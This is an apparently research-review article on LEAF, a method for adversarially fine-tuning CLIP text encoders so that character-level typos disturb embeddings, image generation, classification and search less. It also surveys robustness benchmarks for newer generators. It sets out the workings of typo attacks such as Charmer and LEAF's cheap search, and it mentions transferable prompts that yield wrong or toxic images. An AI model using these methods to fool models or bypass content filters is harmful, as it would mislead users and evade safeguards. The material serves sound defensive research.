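$$\big|\cos(g_\omega(x),\psi(t))-\cos(g_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\lVert g_0(x)\rVert_2},\frac{2}{\lVert g_\omega(x)\rVert_2}\right)\lVert g_\omega(x)-g_0(x)\rVert_2$$

For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, none of its similarities can change by more than 0.1. The theorem covers tasks that compare embeddings, such as search and classification. An image generator uses its input in a more complicated way, so close embeddings are a good reason to expect similar pictures but don't guarantee them.

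### The same objective for text

LEAF replaces the pixel changes with character edits. With $f_0$ as the original text encoder and $f_\theta$ as the copy in training, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\substack{d_{\text{Lev}}(S_i,S_i')\le k\\ S_i'\in\mathcal{C}(S_i)}}\;\big\lVert f_0(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\big\rVert_2^2$$

For the example prompt, the copy should encode "A red bsll on green grass under a blue sky." the way the original encoder encodes the same sentence with "ball". The original stays frozen to give the copy a fixed target. If the loss compared the copy only with itself, the copy could minimize the loss by giving every text the same vector.

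Struppek and colleagues used one term for ordinary prompts and another for look-alikes. LEAF needs only one because the unaltered caption is itself within $k$ edits of the caption. If the worst squared distance for a caption is $L$, then the copy's vector for the correct spelling is within $\sqrt{L}$ of the original's. The copy's own vectors for the correct and misspelled captions can't be far apart either:

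$$\lVert f_\theta(S)-f_\theta(S')\rVert\le\lVert f_\theta(S)-f_0(S)\rVert+\lVert f_0(S)-f_\theta(S')\rVert\le 2\sqrt{L}$$

This closeness lets a developer swap the new encoder into Stable Diffusion without retraining the generator. Training the encoder requires captions but no images.

How nearly the same? Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the squared distance on news stories from AG-News, using Charmer to find the worst single edit. These are the results for CLIP ViT-L/14, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses:

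| Text given to the encoder | Original encoder | After LEAF |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly spelled | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| Worst edit under the no-new-words rule | 58.4 | 23.6 |
| Worst edit of any kind | 82.6 | 41.7 |

The new encoder has drifted a little on correct text, and in exchange the worst permitted typo does 60% less damage by this measure. That is a real improvement, but far from making "bsll" equivalent to "ball". (Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 4 apart in squared distance, so the losses also show that LEAF, like FARE, compares embeddings at their full length.)

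Two larger encoders improved less. The loss under the rule fell by 45% for ViT-H/14, from 73.4 to 40.7, and by 41% for ViT-g/14, from 112.3 to 66.0. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that larger models have higher losses because their embeddings have more dimensions. That could explain the higher losses but not the smaller percentage drops.

### An attack cheap enough for training

Charmer was the obvious choice for the inner maximum, but it is slow, partly because the number of edits it tries depends on the length of the text. A batch of 128 captions then gives 128 piles of candidates of different sizes, which are awkward to process together. LEAF's attack tries the same number for every caption:

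1. Pick 50 positions at random, counting the empty slots between characters as positions, and put a space in each in turn.
2. Keep the position where the space moved the embedding furthest from its target.
3. Put 50 random characters in that position, one at a time, and keep the most damaging.

If the attacker may make more than one edit, the procedure repeats, starting from the altered caption. When the no-new-words rule is on, any candidate that breaks it reverts to the caption before that edit.

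The 50 draws can repeat, so on average they cover about 38 of the red-ball prompt's 87 positions. The attack takes 100 evaluations, compared with 2,107 for Charmer. For a full batch, the encoder processes 6,400 altered captions in each of the two rounds.

To measure the effect of the shortcut, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a small CLIP text encoder, ViT-B/32, for one pass over the data with each attack. They repeated this with three random seeds, then used the full version of Charmer to test how well every encoder sorted AG-News stories by topic. CLIP does this by comparing a story with one picture for each topic and choosing the most similar.

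| Attack used in training | Seconds per batch of 128 | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 positions | 118.19 | 76.70% | 60.17% |
| Charmer, 1 position | 15.17 | 76.37% | 60.20% |
| LEAF, 50 candidates | 3.23 | 76.63% | 59.80% |
| LEAF, 20 candidates | 1.83 | 76.87% | 58.30% |

With 50 candidates, LEAF lost about 0.4 points of adversarial accuracy, about as much as the results varied between seeds. It was 37 times faster than the full Charmer and nearly five times faster than the one-position version, so the study overstates the speedup when it calls LEAF "an order of magnitude faster" than the fastest Charmer. The full Charmer was no better for training than the one-position version, so finding the worst typo each time apparently adds little, at least over a single pass.

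### The training run

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the main models on the first 80,000 captions of DataComp-small, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They made 30 passes through the captions in batches of 128, with one edit per caption, 50 candidates and the no-new-words rule. The learning rate rose over the first 1,400 steps to 0.00001, a low value suited to small adjustments to a finished model, and then declined. Training each text encoder needed only one graphics processor.

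Thirty passes come to 18,750 batches. At the speeds in the table, the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF, a little over three days with one-position Charmer and almost 26 days with full Charmer. The time saved justifies developing the faster attack, although encoders larger than ViT-B/32 need more time.

### Why the rule against new words matters more in training

Training on edits such as "bear" to "beer" blurs the two words, and the squared distance makes the effect easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose the original encoder gives the "bear" caption the vector $a$ and the same caption with "beer" the vector $b$. A share $p$ of the times that the new encoder gets "beer", it is really an altered "bear" and the target is $a$. The rest of the time the target is $b$. The output with the lowest average loss is the weighted average $(1-p)b+pa$. If the same happens in reverse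 for "bear", the difference between the two outputs is

$$\big[(1-p)a+pb\big]-\big[(1-p)b+pa\big]=(1-2p)(a-b)$$

With $p=1/4$, the two words end up half as far apart as they were.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found this kind of crowding when they embedded "a photo of a" followed by each of ten ImageNet category names and measured the average distance between the embeddings. Without the rule, the embeddings moved closer together as the training attack became stronger. CLIP labels a photograph by finding the category name with the most similar embedding, so crowded names are easier to confuse, even when the photograph and the spelling are unaltered. Few category names are a single letter apart, so much of the crowding must be indirect. An encoder that merges thousands of pairs like "bear" and "beer" may lose some ability to separate words in general.

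Training the text encoder to ignore misspellings lowers ImageNet accuracy. The starting model paired OpenAI's text encoder with an image encoder fine-tuned with FARE, according to LEAF-CLIP's model card *CLIP-ViT-L-FARE2*. It correctly classified 74.7% of ImageNet photographs and, under a one-character attack, 44.5% of AG-News stories. The image encoder stayed the same, so every change below comes from the text encoder. The table shows ImageNet accuracy first, then AG-News accuracy under attack.

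| Candidates per step | Trained without the rule | Trained with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7% / 57.6% | 74.7% / 54.4% |
| 2 | 74.5% / 60.7% | 74.8% / 56.9% |
| 5 | 72.0% / 62.9% | 74.8% / 58.6% |
| 10 | 70.1% / 64.8% | 74.8% / 59.9% |
| 20 | 67.5% / 65.2% | 73.6% / 60.7% |
| 50 | 65.5% / 66.3% | 72.6% / 63.2% |

With 50 candidates, training lowered ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points without the rule and by 2.1 points with it, but the rule also reduced adversarial accuracy by 3.1 points. When the training attack could make two edits per caption, ImageNet accuracy fell to 53.3% without the rule and was 70.5% with it. AG-News accuracy under attack was 63.5% with the rule, barely higher than when the training attack made one edit.

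A weaker attack can also limit the damage to ImageNet accuracy, so the rule may be less necessary than the bottom row of the table suggests. Training with only five candidates and no rule gave 72.0% and 62.9%, almost the same as the chosen setting, with a tenth of the evaluations. Training with two candidates and no rule did at least as well on both measures as training with 20 candidates and the rule.

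This comparison probably understates the rule's value for image prompts. The AG-News test let the attacker change one word into another, so an encoder scored better if it treated "beer" as "bear". Someone who wants a picture of a beer needs the encoder to distinguish the two words. A fairer comparison would attack both kinds of encoder under the rule and check whether correctly spelled pairs such as "bear" and "beer" still produce different pictures.

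In the first row of the table, the attack has only one candidate, so this is training on random typos. With the rule, it raised adversarial accuracy from 44.5% to 54.4%, and searching over 50 candidates added another 8.8 points. Pruthi and colleagues found that training on random typos did not help their film-review classifier against a worst-case edit, so the benefit evidently depends on the model and how it learns.

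Under this rule, LEAF would train on misspellings of "bear" but not of "smurf", because misspelling a word that isn't in the dictionary doesn't lower the word count. Most brand and character names would be left out for the same reason, so any protection for them has to come from training on other words.

### Checking the cheap attack against every possible edit

An encoder trained against a weak attack might learn to resist only that attack. To rule this out, Abad Rocamora and colleagues took 100 AG-News stories and computed the loss for every text one character edit away from each, before and after training. For a story of 240 characters and an alphabet of 100 characters, that is up to 48,581 texts, whereas LEAF's attack evaluates 100.

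The low-compute attack underestimated the true worst case, but by less as the number of candidates grew. Training with this attack lowered the true worst case, including for edits that break the no-new-words rule. The improvement is therefore not an artefact of a poor search, at least for one edit.

Training doesn't have to find the worst typo in any single pass, because LEAF draws new positions in a caption on each pass. Over 30 passes it makes 1,500 draws, enough to reach nearly every position in an ordinary caption. The attack probably also comes closer to the worst case on captions than it did in this check, because 50 draws cover about 44% of the positions in the red-ball prompt but only about 10% in a 240-character story.

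The random draws don't cover every kind of edit equally. The published algorithm takes its characters from the alphabet, so it can insert or replace a character but never delete one, although leaving out a letter is a common mistake. The brute-force check did include deletions, so even the worst deletion is now less harmful than the worst edit used to be.

A bigger gap is that the encoder is trained on hardly any words joined by a letter that replaces the space, such as "woodenitable" for "wooden table". The attack first tests each position by putting a space there. This changes nothing where there is already a space, so that position gets the lowest possible score and the attack almost never tries a letter there.

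The study's ten COCO examples for Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest that this matters. Charmer replaced a space with a letter in one of its 20 edits against the original encoder and in 11 of 20 against the LEAF encoder, as in "Aqkitchen withra refrigerator". The same rule against new words applied to both encoders, so it can't explain the difference.

Ten captions are a small sample, and joined words may be harder to learn, since the edit damages two words at once. Repeating the training with a different test character, or deleting the space at those positions as Charmer does, would show how much of the weakness comes from the attack.

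### Does the training protect the vectors that Stable Diffusion uses?

LEAF's objective uses the pooled embedding, a single vector, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the full sequence of token vectors. The notes that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published with their models explain how to load the text encoder and get both outputs, but not which output the training loss used. Going by the formula, the loss applied only to the pooled embedding.

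The end-token vector should benefit most. If the matrix $W_t$, which turns it into the pooled embedding, stays about the same, two texts with similar pooled embeddings should mostly have similar end-token vectors. The exception is a difference in a direction that $W_t$ shrinks. If $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which $W_t$ scales any direction, then

$$\lVert h_{\text{end}}-h'_{\text{end}}\rVert\le\frac{\lVert e-e'\rVert}{\sigma}$$

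and a very small $\sigma$ would leave room for large changes that the loss barely registers.

The loss doesn't directly constrain the other output vectors. The end token uses the word vectors only as they were before the last layer, so the last layer's changes to the vector for "ball" don't affect the pooled embedding. The filler tokens can't affect it either, because they come after the end token. In principle, training could leave all of these vectors sensitive to typos, or even make them worse for correct prompts.

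In practice, the token vectors seem not to have drifted far. All positions share the same weights, so a change that makes the encoder treat "bsll" as "ball" for the end token is likely to help at other positions too. The end tokens used as filler should behave much like the first one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also still works with the new encoder. Its average CLIPScore on correctly spelled COCO captions was 31.00, compared with 31.50 before, which would be hard to explain if the vectors had drifted far. The vectors for individual words, which seem to carry details such as colour, are the least certain.

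Misspellings that change the number of tokens would complicate training on the full sequence. If "bsll" takes up two tokens, every later word moves one place, so the vector for "on" now sits where "green" used to be. A loss that compared the sequences place by place would penalize the encoder for this harmless shift. The last few dozen places hold filler in both versions, so they avoid this problem, and adding them to the loss would cover most of what Stable Diffusion receives for a short prompt.

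## What a retrained encoder changes in images, search and classification

LEAF's training objective concerns only vectors, so it can't show whether the images improve. To test this, Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the retrained text encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and left the image generators unchanged. They ran Charmer separately against each encoder, under the rule against new English words. Reusing the misspellings that fooled the original encoder would have made the retrained one look more robust than it was.

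The table shows average CLIPScores on COCO captions, always measured against the correctly spelled caption.

| Edits | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

In both generators, three edits against LEAF do about as much damage as two against the original encoders, so a determined attacker needs only about one more edit to get the same effect.

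On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LEAF lowers the score by half a point when the caption is spelled correctly and raises it by only 0.43 points after the worst single edit. In a mixture of these two cases, more than half of the captions would need to contain a worst-case typo before LEAF raised the average score. For SDXL, that share is only about 9%, because the new encoders lower the score on correct captions by almost nothing.

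The original encoder does better in one case on Flickr30k. After one edit, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 30.72 with the original encoder and 30.37 with LEAF. The attack lowered LEAF's score less (2.26 points compared with 2.55), but LEAF started 0.64 points lower. With 5,000 captions, the 0.35 gap is too large to put down to chance. However, LEAF scores higher in the same test on a second measure, the CLIP similarity between the generated picture and the photograph that the caption describes (67.54 compared with 66.43). After two edits LEAF is ahead on both measures, and with SDXL it is ahead after one.

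### What the pictures look like

With the original encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of the altered captions produced a lizard and a gun. Against LEAF, Charmer's best alterations of the same two captions were "A -oman posing for the camera standing onoskis." and "The people are posing forza group bhoto." According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the resulting pictures stayed closer to the topic.

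With SDXL's original encoders, two of the first five COCO captions produced unrelated pictures. With LEAF, all five pictures resembled what their captions described, though some contained errors. For a caption altered to begin "ahree teddy bears", the picture showed the wrong number of teddy bears. The encoder apparently preserved the subject but lost the word that the edit damaged.

In the stop sign example, the altered caption read "A 3top sign is mounted upside-downton it's post.", and the lettering in SDXL's picture appears to read "DOWTTWON". Charmer had replaced the space in "down on" with a "t", which gives "downton", one letter short of "downtown". If the encoder represented it as "downtown", it did roughly what its training encourages, which is to treat a misspelling as the word it resembles, but that was the wrong word.

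The researchers used the first five captions in the dataset rather than choosing flattering ones, but five are too few to estimate how often the subject still appears in the picture. The researchers also judged the pictures themselves.

Fewer pictures also triggered Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual and other unsafe content. After two edits on COCO, the share fell from 2.16% with the original encoder to 0.62% with LEAF, or from about 108 pictures to 31. SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned by other researchers to avoid such content, reached 1.08%, although it did slightly better than LEAF after three edits. The attack was not designed to produce unsafe pictures, so these figures are weak evidence about what happens when someone deliberately misspells a prompt to get them.

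### Why the embedding improves more than the picture

After one character edit to a COCO caption, the similarity between the embeddings of the correct and misspelled captions is 0.87 with LEAF, compared with 0.56 with the original encoder. The score for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 rises only slightly with LEAF, from 27.53 to 27.96.

Part of the gap comes from LEAF's lower starting score, so comparing the points each encoder loses to the attack is fairer. SafeCLIP is useful here because it wasn't trained to resist misspellings.

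| Encoder in SD 1.5, one edit | COCO: text similarity | COCO: points lost | Flickr30k: text similarity | Flickr30k: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.56 | 3.97 | 0.63 | 2.55 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.72 | 3.53 | 0.77 | 2.84 |
| LEAF | 0.87 | 3.04 | 0.90 | 2.26 |

On COCO, LEAF loses about a quarter fewer points than the original encoder, a modest improvement compared with the change in similarity. One reason may be that similarity scores aren't comparable between encoders. Each encoder measures similarity with its own embeddings, and fine-tuning can apparently push all of an encoder's embeddings closer together, so a similarity of 0.87 in one encoder may be no better than a lower figure in another. On Flickr30k, for example, SafeCLIP's similarity is well above the original encoder's, but its pictures lose more points.

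The results after more edits also suggest that the two encoders' similarity scores aren't on a common scale. After three edits, LEAF's similarity falls to 0.60, close to the original encoder's 0.56 after one edit, but the pictures score 22.59 and 27.53 respectively. One could put the encoders on a common scale by measuring the similarity each gives to pairs of unrelated captions and treating that value as zero, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't report that value.

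Another possible reason is that LEAF's objective stabilizes the pooled embedding, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the full sequence. Results from SDXL weakly support this, since its generator also receives the larger encoder's pooled embedding directly. LEAF reduced the damage from one edit on COCO by 32% in SDXL, compared with 23% in Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the two generators differ in many other ways, so I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

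The attack also makes different edits for different encoders. Against LEAF it often joined words together, which may harm the picture more than the pooled embedding suggests. Giving both encoders the same misspelled captions would remove this difference. It would also show how much LEAF helps with the typos people usually make in prompts, which the worst-case scores don't measure.

### Sorting texts and finding photographs

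The training helps more in classification and image search, as expected, since both use the pooled embedding itself. With the FARE image encoder, accuracy on AG-News under the worst single edit that Charmer found rose from 44.5% to 63.2%, while accuracy on unaltered stories fell only from 78.7% to 78.0%. With CLIP's original image encoder, accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% to 60.1%, so most of the benefit comes from the retrained text encoder.

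LEAF was trained on single edits, but it remained more accurate than the original encoder with up to five. The original encoder's accuracy was close to zero from four edits onwards. LEAF also raised accuracy under attack from 17.9% to 34.7% when Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared stories with a phrase for each category, such as "Business News", instead of a picture.

Reviews are a harder test. The table shows accuracy when the model has to decide whether a review is positive or negative.

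| Reviews | Original, no attack | LEAF, no attack | Original, one edit | LEAF, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 71.2% | 71.9% | 6.8% | 23.2% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 61.6% | 61.4% | 13.7% | 31.0% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 80.9% | 82.0% | 21.0% | 43.8% |

There are only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. LEAF improves accuracy by 16 to 23 points, but it still scores below 50% under attack. CLIP was never very good at this task, and presumably many of its correct answers were so close that a small change could reverse them.

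To test image search, Abad Rocamora and colleagues altered 1,000 COCO captions so that each caption's embedding moved closer to that of an unrelated sentence, such as "A group of teenagers vandalizes a public statue." They measured recall at rank one, the share of captions for which the right photograph comes first, and averaged it over three target sentences.

| Model | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
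|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, original | 49.11% | 37.31% | 30.66% |
| ViT-L/14, robust | 48.71% | 45.06% | 40.22% |
| ViT-H/14, original | 58.64% | 47.81% | 39.26% |
| ViT-H/14, robust | 56.80% | 52.97% | 49.31% |
| ViT-g/14, original | 60.64% | 47.93% | 37.51% |
| ViT-g/14, robust | 55.98% | 52.30% | 48.71% |

With two character edits to the caption, the robust models find the right photograph about 10 points more often. With correct captions, they find it less often, by 0.4 points for the smallest model and up to 4.7 points for ViT-g/14. But both the image and text encoders in the robust models are new, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain or loss comes from LEAF. For ViT-g/14, much of the loss could come from the image encoder. Replacing only that encoder lowered ImageNet accuracy from 77.8% to 73.8%, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues suspect they trained it with too small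 a batch size.

In the detailed search results, the original model reached about 30% recall after two edits. An encoder trained on one random edit per caption, with no search for a damaging one, reached about 36%, and one trained with the full search over 50 candidates reached about 40%. Training on random typos therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement, though the new image encoder may be responsible for some of it.

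### Recovering a caption from its embedding

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried to reconstruct 100 COCO captions from their embeddings. For each caption, they started with random tokens and used gradients over 3,000 steps to find text with a matching embedding. For ViT-L/14, the recovered text contained 34.4% of the original words with the original encoder and 46.4% with LEAF. For the larger encoders, LEAF raised this share by 11 to 16 percentage points.

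For the caption "An office cubicle with four different types of computers," the search recovered "four" and fragments such as "computically" from the original ViT-H/14 encoder. It recovered "with four different computers" and "office" from the LEAF version, along with some stray fragments.

The LEAF paper concludes that its encoders are more interpretable, by analogy with image models, where training against attacks tends to produce gradients that make more sense to people. The result suggests that following LEAF's gradients leads to real words more often. This is a fairly narrow kind of interpretability, since recovering a caption doesn't explain how the encoder turned it into a vector. For ViT-L/14, the recovered texts are still missing more than half of the words, and the order is mostly lost. Their score on BLEU, which takes order into account and has a maximum of 100, rose only from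 8.3 to 12.2.

The search also came closer to its goal with LEAF, reaching a similarity of 0.95 compared with 0.89, so some of the extra words may appear only because the search gets stuck less often. Easier recovery is a disadvantage for anyone who stores embeddings of private text and hopes nobody can read them.

### Everyday queries

Tran and Rossetto independently tested a LEAF model, the robust ViT-H/14, in their video-search study of seven models. They call it FARE2-H14. It was among the most stable when they changed the case or punctuation of a query or added ordinary typing errors. It and EVA02-L14, which uses a large language model as its text encoder, had the two lowest brittleness scores, meaning that their rankings were less prone to disproportionate changes when the embedding moved slightly.

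Tran and Rossetto point out that the symbols and digits in LEAF's training are unlike what people type into a search box, yet the training seems to have helped with ordinary typos too. However, reducing a query to its keywords or paraphrasing it still changed the rankings considerably.

A model is scored on whether it returns the same frames before and after an edit, so one that always returned the same irrelevant frames would get a perfect score. No independent group appears to have repeated the tests on image generators, where the evidence for LEAF is weakest.

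### Whole words and combined attacks

There is little reason to expect training on misspellings to help with changed words. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) trained two sentence encoders based on BERT, one of them with misspelled copies of sentences in half of its training pairs. The misspellings helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected just as well against character noise and kept the encoder robust to word-level noise. These encoders aren't CLIP, but the method would be easy to try on it.

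Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out word-level attacks because they often change the meaning. They call LEAF the first study to adversarially fine-tune CLIP's text encoders, but this is true only for misspellings. A year earlier, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, trained both of CLIP's encoders against altered pictures and captions with replaced words. They matched each altered picture with its correct caption and each altered caption with its correct picture. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, which they also used for training.

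| Model | No attack | Altered picture | Altered words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.16% | 0.79% | 13.65% | 1.80% |
| After training | 67.79% | 46.58% | 41.34% | 30.02% |

The word attack mostly replaced the name of the category, so some of its successes are probably reasonable responses to the changed text, just as a picture of a peafowl is a reasonable response to a prompt that says "peafowl".

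The last column matters for LEAF because Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their image and text encoders separately and never attacked them together. They acknowledge that such attacks could still work. Zhou and colleagues did train the two encoders together, and attacking both inputs still lowered accuracy 11 points below the result for words alone. The missing test matters for search and classification, but not for an ordinary text-to-image prompt, which has no input picture to alter.

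### Blind spots that the tests share with the training

LEAF's training attack and Charmer both test positions with a space, so they tend to miss letters added at the edge of a word, as in "ballx". An encoder could remain weak against these edits without the tests showing it. The check of every possible single edit on 100 news stories offers some reassurance, but there is no such check for images or for pairs of edits, which a greedy search can miss.

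The picture scores have a similar problem, because they all come from a CLIP model. CLIPScore is unreliable for numbers, so if LEAF tends to keep the bears from a prompt but not the "three", CLIPScore will make its pictures look better than a person would judge them. Having people compare pairs of pictures without knowing which encoder produced each one would settle this at moderate cost.

The captions are also plain English descriptions of photographs. Because LEAF's word-count rule relies on an English dictionary, a misspelling of the German "Hund" would normally not appear in the training. Tran and Rossetto also used only English queries, so the effect on other languages is untested.

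## Image generators with newer text encoders

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested LEAF's encoders only in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which both use CLIP. Many later generators use a language model as the text encoder, alongside CLIP or in place of it.

| Generator | Text encoder |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL |
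| Qwen-Image-2.0 (2026) | Qwen3-VL |

T5 is a Google language model trained only on text. According to *oboro* (2025), which describes a generator that also uses T5, developers began using T5 because CLIP does not handle complex sentences well, or text that should appear in the picture.

Qwen2.5-VL is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing it as the text encoder: its training has already aligned language with pictures, it is still good at ordinary language tasks, and it can take a picture as input, which makes image editing possible. The generator uses the vectors from the model's last layer. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design with Qwen3-VL, which stays frozen, as CLIP does in Stable Diffusion.

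These encoders are much larger than CLIP's, but size alone does not reliably predict how well they handle typos. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey, warns against a "bigger-encoder-is-better" view and notes that generators often fail to use information contained in their text embeddings. A language model could therefore encode "bsll" as "ball" and the generator could still leave the ball out of the picture.

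### Why a typo still changes the input

Like CLIP, T5 receives tokens rather than letters. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette et al., 2022) illustrates how its tokenizer works with the sentence "I saw two elephants at the zoo yesterday." The tokenizer gives "yesterday" a single ID, splits "elephants" into "elephant" and "s", and splits "zoo" into single letters. A typo such as "yestreday" therefore breaks the word into fragments, as it would in CLIP.

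T5 may cope better with those fragments. Its encoder can use the words on either side of a fragment, whereas CLIP's text encoder can use only the words before it, so "on green grass" can't help with "bsll" in the red-ball prompt. Language models such as T5 are also trained on a great deal of ordinary writing, including typos.

Some evidence comes from language models that answer questions in text. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) altered questions in several ways, including by adding spelling mistakes, and checked whether the answers stayed the same. Qwen2.5-72B was consistent on 96.15% of questions with known answers, but on only 66.15% of open-ended ones. This is weak evidence about image generators, because they use a language model's internal vectors rather than its finished answers.

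### Tests on newer generators

The same study also tested eight image generators. It took image descriptions written by a language model, altered them, and used CLIPScore to compare the pictures before and after. These are five of the eight:

| Generator | CLIPScore, original | Change after alteration | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 33.64 | −1.37 | 92.98 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 33.44 | −0.86 | 94.03 |
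| DALL-E 3 | 32.97 | +0.19 | 94.42 |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 32.05 | −0.05 | 94.73 |
| Kolors | 32.62 | −0.44 | 94.77 |

The robustness score is

$$\left(1-\frac{|\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}}-\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{altered}}|}{\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}}}\right)\times 100\%$$

so a higher score means steadier pictures, although the study's text at one point describes it the other way round.

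For FLUX 1.1 Pro, the average barely changed, yet the robustness score implies a typical change of 5.3%, or about 1.7 points. Both can be true only if the study calculated the change for each prompt separately and the rises and falls nearly cancelled out. Some of the change in individual prompts probably comes from the choice of seed.

Playground v2.5 lost the most, and it has the same CLIP encoders as SDXL. The other results are weak evidence that T5 and the language models handle misspellings better, because the scores combine spelling mistakes with seven other kinds of alteration, including emojis, hashtags, mixed languages and irrelevant sentences. The spelling mistakes also weren't chosen to do the most damage, so the small drops are little guide to how the generators would perform under an attack such as Charmer.

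*MMDT* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, attacked a few stand-in models, kept the prompts that fooled them, and tested those prompts on other generators. Typos appear only in the object task, where the image has to contain a particular object, and the overall score for that task combines them with prompts that end in an optimised suffix. Over 681 prompts, FLUX drew the right object 86.0% of the time, DALL-E 3 85.0%, DALL-E 2 77.0%, SDXL 74.2% and Amazon's Nova Canvas 70.1%.

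Nova Canvas did worse than the older SDXL, so newer generators do not always score higher. Part of FLUX's lead may not reflect robustness, because a generator that draws objects more reliably from ordinary prompts will tend to do better here too. FLUX failed on 14% of the prompts, but these were designed to fool other systems, and an attack on its own encoders might well cause more failures.

*RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent benchmark of this kind. It compares attacks by how often they succeed, how well they transfer between systems, how stealthy they are, and whether they produce wrong or toxic pictures. On most of the systems, the most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. It also provides 1,439 prompts that produce wrong or attacker-chosen pictures and 173 that produce toxic ones, all of which work across a wide range of systems.

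That is good evidence that damaging prompts can transfer. The 60% figure describes the strongest attacks regardless of edit type, so it is not a success rate for misspellings. The 1,439 prompts were also selected for their strength, so a new generator's failure rate on them would reflect its worst cases more than its performance under typical attacks.

No published study appears to have searched for the one or two most damaging typos against a generator that uses T5 or a vision-language model, so it is unknown how robust these generators are to a determined character-level attack. In 2023, Gao and colleagues tested only DALL-E 2 besides their main target and left other architectures to future work.

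The experiment looks feasible because an encoder-only attack needs only the encoder, and T5 and Qwen2.5-VL are both public. The main difficulty is choosing what to minimise. CLIP provides one vector for the whole text, but T5 and Qwen2.5-VL give a vector for each token, and a typo can change the number of tokens. Averaging the token vectors would give one vector per text, though the average might hide a large change to one important word. For FLUX.1, the search would also have to target CLIP and T5 together, much as Charmer targeted both of SDXL's encoders.

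### Encoders that receive letters

Another approach is to give the encoder the characters themselves. Liu and colleagues call such encoders character-aware, and call CLIP and T5 character-blind. Their main example is ByT5, a version of T5 that takes bytes as input, the numbers a computer uses to store text. An ordinary English letter is one byte, so "ball" gives four inputs, and changing it to "bsll" changes only one.

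A look-alike letter would still alter the input. The Cyrillic "а" takes two bytes, and neither matches the byte for the Latin "a".

To test how well T5 and ByT5 encode spelling, Liu and colleagues trained each model to spell out a given word letter by letter while keeping its encoder frozen. On the most common 1% of English words, the largest T5 got 66% right and the largest ByT5 got 98%. These common words were among T5's worst because it stores 87% of them as single tokens, and a token's ID number doesn't show which letters the word contains.

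The researchers then trained image generators on the same pictures for the same number of steps, changing only the text encoder. Each generator drew signs bearing 500 different words, four times per word, and a text-recognition program read the results. Character-aware encoders raised accuracy from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. The advantage may be larger, because when the researchers checked a sample by hand, 34% of the errors that the program reported for the character-aware ByT5 were correct spellings, compared with 9% for T5.

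The gain held even for a ByT5 encoder 43% smaller than the T5 it outperformed, so size does not explain it. The mistakes also suggest that the T5 generators lack knowledge of spelling. For irregular past-tense verbs, they wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of pictures, as in "fighted" for "fought", while the character-aware generators never did.

The purely character-level generators were worse at following the rest of the prompt. Raters compared pictures for 200 general prompts and thought T5's matched the text better on 60% of them. The ByT5 generators sometimes left out an object or gave one its usual colour instead of the colour requested. Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They did not tune the setting that controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, and ByT5, which is multilingual, was trained on about 70 times less English than T5.

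A mixed encoder joined the output of the largest T5 to that of a small ByT5, and was only 4.8% bigger than the T5 alone. It kept most of the improvement in spelling, and raters no longer clearly preferred T5 alone on general prompts.

### Drawing a word and tolerating a typo are different abilities

Liu and colleagues did not test whether a character-aware encoder also protects against typos. Reproducing exact spelling and tolerating typos partly conflict. To draw a sign that reads "bsll", the generator needs an encoder that keeps "bsll" distinct from "ball", but drawing a ball when the user mistypes the word requires one that treats the two alike, as LEAF trains encoders to do.

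A good generator would have to correct some misspellings and reproduce others, depending on the context. Given the prompt "a bsll next to a sign that reads 'bsll'", it should probably draw a ball and leave the text on the sign as it is. Access to the letters might help an encoder learn this distinction, since "bsll" and "ball" share three of their four bytes. It could equally make the encoder more sensitive to small changes, because every changed letter appears in its input.

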